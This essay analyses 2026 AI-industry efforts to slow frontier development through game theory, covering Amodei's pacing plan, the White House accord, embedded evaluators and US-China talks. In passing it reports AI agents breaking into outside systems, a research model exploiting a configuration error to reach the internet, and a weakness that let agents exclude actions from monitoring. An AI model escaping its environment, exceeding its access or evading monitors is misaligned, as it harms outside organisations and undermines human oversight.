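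Signing required very little, and some signatories had strong doubts. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many developers would hold back. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the statement's main value was to build shared awareness that coordination was necessary. Global games theory gives some support to this view, since a public list of senior staff who signed makes developers less uncertain about what their rivals fear.

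In August OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into outside systems, each paused some of their training. Both companies gave something up by pausing, but each was responding to its own failures, and neither had made its pause depend on the other's.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei went further than the July statement and called on developers to slow down now. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a swarm of AI agents could go after targets nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. A company that took this advice would count the danger from its own models as well as from its rivals', which would lower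 its payoff from racing alone (T).

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

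Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second and third steps need partners.

Berkowitz records that Musk replied "Dario is right" after an hour and that Altman agreed about ninety minutes later. Hassabis said that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected to a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

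The three who agreed did not all support the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about loss of control inside a laboratory. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that measures such as monitoring were worthwhile despite significant drawbacks. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Musk nor Altman fully endorsed Amodei's plan.

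Altman said in an interview that Friday that OpenAI would forgo selling shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He was not responding to Amodei's essay, which appeared the next day. Postponing a share sale also does not slow a training run.

### How much the American lead allows

Amodei hoped a slowdown would give developers an extra year or two before their models reached critical capabilities. He also wrote that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. If that lead is shorter than a year, American restraint alone cannot provide the extra time he hoped for.

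Commentators disagree about the length of that lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger Western dominance. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the United States has more room than Amodei thinks, especially because a Chinese developer that caught up would not necessarily push the frontier much further.

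Amodei proposes protecting the United States' lead over China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. These measures would make it safer for American companies to hold back, but they also give China less reason to trust American intentions. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

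David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. A refusal would show that a company will not slow down alone, but it would be weak evidence of insincerity, because a company that would gladly join a reliable pact might still refuse to go first.

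Altman accepted part of the argument. He said OpenAI did not need a new law or an exemption from competition law before it addressed safety, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Without an exemption, companies would find it harder to adopt a joint limit on pace than to improve their own safety individually. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the newspaper that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" because of the cooperation it would take between companies and governments. She suggested making AI companies more responsible for the harm they cause, or limiting their access to electricity and water. Either measure would change companies' payoffs without requiring them to trust one another.

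### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Taken at face value, this is the view of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who thinks the gain from winning outweighs the danger and would use a rival's restraint to get ahead. But a president who privately wanted an agreement might say the same thing to avoid looking eager. According to Alberto, Altman responded by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, in effect offering him a larger personal payoff from joint restraint.

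On 29 September Trump met technology executives and presented a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

The accord has a wider membership than Amodei's plan because it requires less. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, but Meta could still sign the accord because a company can admit auditors without slowing its AI development. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, had warned earlier that month that outside auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public.

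### Eleven days without training

OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models shortly before the accord. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

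OpenAI paused training for eleven days because its own security had failed, and resumed when it believed it had fixed the problem. It did not wait to see what anyone else would do. Although eleven days is a real loss for a company that may be only months ahead of its rivals, the pause is evidence that a short stop can be worthwhile even for a company acting alone.

OpenAI's pause in training shows how poorly rivals can track one another's restraint. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of the restart to 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. A rival that had also paused, and relied on public announcements to know when to restart, would have held back alone for those three weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, such delays mean that a developer needs more confidence before it will slow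 down.

Outsiders could not fully check the repairs either. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents exclude hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

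### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could shorten such delays. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. By contrast, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

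Giving METR access is a larger commitment than a signature because METR could embarrass Anthropic, and Anthropic could not easily withdraw the access afterwards without drawing attention to the reason. But evaluators can verify only the limits that a company has adopted. Unless Anthropic and its rivals limit how fast they develop AI, METR can tell rivals how carefully Anthropic is developing it, but not whether Anthropic is racing.

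OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In October it had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva.

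*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If this reading is right, the weak accord that everyone had signed replaced Altman's stronger promise as the standard for OpenAI's conduct. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic has not delivered everything that "employee-like" suggests, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. Competition makes verification necessary, but it also limits how much verification companies will accept.

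METR is present in both companies, so it could still become the kind of shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett recommend, able to tell each company whether the other was keeping to a joint limit. It would need permission to do so, and income that did not depend on the companies it was judging. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators' main problem was money.

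The pledge on evaluators is also the clearest case so far of one developer copying another's restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals follow to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman copied the pledge within hours, but OpenAI took two months to sign its agreements and, if Mowshowitz is right, copied the pledge only in part. Mowshowitz also objects that a company must stay near the frontier to have this influence, so it also draws its rivals into a faster race for superintelligence.

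### What Anthropic would do if everyone stopped

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing, with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrated its belief in these principles. Anthropic's six-week training delay came without a matching promise from any rival. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits that would bind OpenAI only if others agreed.

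The second essay also suggests how Amodei ranks the outcomes. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do, so the other two would still apply if every developer in the world stopped.

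Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer would show whether he objects to pausing alone or to pausing at all. If he would refuse even a universal pause, then a full stop is not the outcome he would prefer if everyone cooperated, and no assurance about China would persuade him to join one. He could still be in a stag hunt over pacing, which he says he wants and which he expects to preserve most of AI's benefits.

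Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the February 2026 policy, which depends on competitors, this promise depends entirely on Anthropic's own judgment, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out that it was wrong. Rivals could not plan around the promise because they could not predict when Anthropic would act on it.

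### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed on another round in November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's government described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

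Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said before Trump's trip to China in November that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct line for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. It is unclear whether the two sides held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

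Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

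Amodei's first essay offers a way to judge how far this goes. He ranked possible agreements with China from the easiest to the hardest:

| Difficulty | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Easiest | A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons |
| Harder | Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release |
| Harder still | A speed limit on AI that improves itself |
| Hardest | A substantial limit on the overall pace of development, or a pause |

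The understanding on military decisions resembles the easiest of these, though it is unwritten. Sharing methods for testing models could lead towards the next. Neither government has offered to slow its AI development.

Amodei argued that the speed limit, which would slow development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", might sacrifice little of each side's strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared it to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited destruction but preserved deterrence. If he is right, T is below R for such a limit, even between states that would never agree to stop.

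Other actions that autumn made it harder for the United States and China to trust each other. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said superintelligence had "some bad elements" and needed watching. The goodwill behind the AI talks partly depends on the wider trade truce, which comes up for renewal in January.

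Governments with almost any ranking of payoffs could agree to talks that demand little of them. Even two states that both prefer racing would want to know whether a cyberattack came from a government or from an escaped AI system, because a mistake could start a war. The incident channel is therefore useful in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and its existence is weak evidence of whether either government would slow down if the other did. China's leaders have at least said publicly that AI must remain under human control, but Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having the same second thoughts about speed as the American companies.

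### Cooperation, caution or self-interest

These events have at least three explanations. One is that developers are slowly moving towards joint restraint. In July they asked for the ability to slow down, in September most of their leaders said they should, and in October and November they let evaluators in. At the end of November one of them postponed a major training run. Each had seen its rivals' earlier steps, and a group that is building trust would start with steps that require little sacrifice and move on to ones that require more.

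Another explanation is that each company did only what it would have done alone. A company whose agents break into other organisations' systems has to reassure its customers and may face lawsuits, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This explanation fits OpenAI's September pause well, since the pause followed an escape, lasted as long as the repairs and ended without reference to any other company. It fits Anthropic's November delay less well, because Anthropic presented its steps that month as a model for rules that would also bind its rivals.

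Critics offer a third explanation, that the leading companies want to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everyone under a waiver from competition law. Berkowitz suggests that the companies also had a defensive motive, since Congress was under pressure to act and publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose.

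A company's position in the race only partly explains whether its leader favours a slowdown. Amodei and Altman, whose companies Alberto considers well ahead of the rest, favour one, while Gomez and Zuckerberg, whose companies Alberto places behind, do not. But Musk and Hassabis, whose companies Alberto also places behind, endorsed Amodei's essay. Musk's version would not slow research, so he gave up little by agreeing.

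A leading AI company can support a pact both out of self-interest and because it really fears catastrophe. If the pact preserves its lead, its payoff from mutual restraint (R) is higher, so it has less reason to cheat. The companies behind it have less reason to join, because the same pact would keep them behind. Commercial advantage is therefore a better guide to which companies will refuse to join or leave first than to whether the leaders are sincere.

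Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares two precedents. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists helped to keep recombinant DNA research from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks. Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died. The article argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. AI developers resemble Boeing in what they stand to earn, though Boeing's managers had no reason to think that carelessness at Airbus would endanger Boeing too.

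The events of 2026 are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because too many causes acted at once. When Amodei published his first essay, AI agents had recently broken out of several companies' controls, a researcher had just left Anthropic with a public warning, congressional elections were less than two months away, and Anthropic was preparing its share sale. Any of these alone might have prompted the same statements.

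A clearer test would be a period when one leading developer visibly held back, its rivals could gain by speeding up, and those rivals had no accidents of their own that might also make them stop. Anthropic's delay comes close. A comparable delay by OpenAI or Google in response would be better evidence for a stag hunt than anything either company has said. If they speed up, they may prefer to race while Anthropic holds back, or they may doubt that it will hold back for longer than six weeks.
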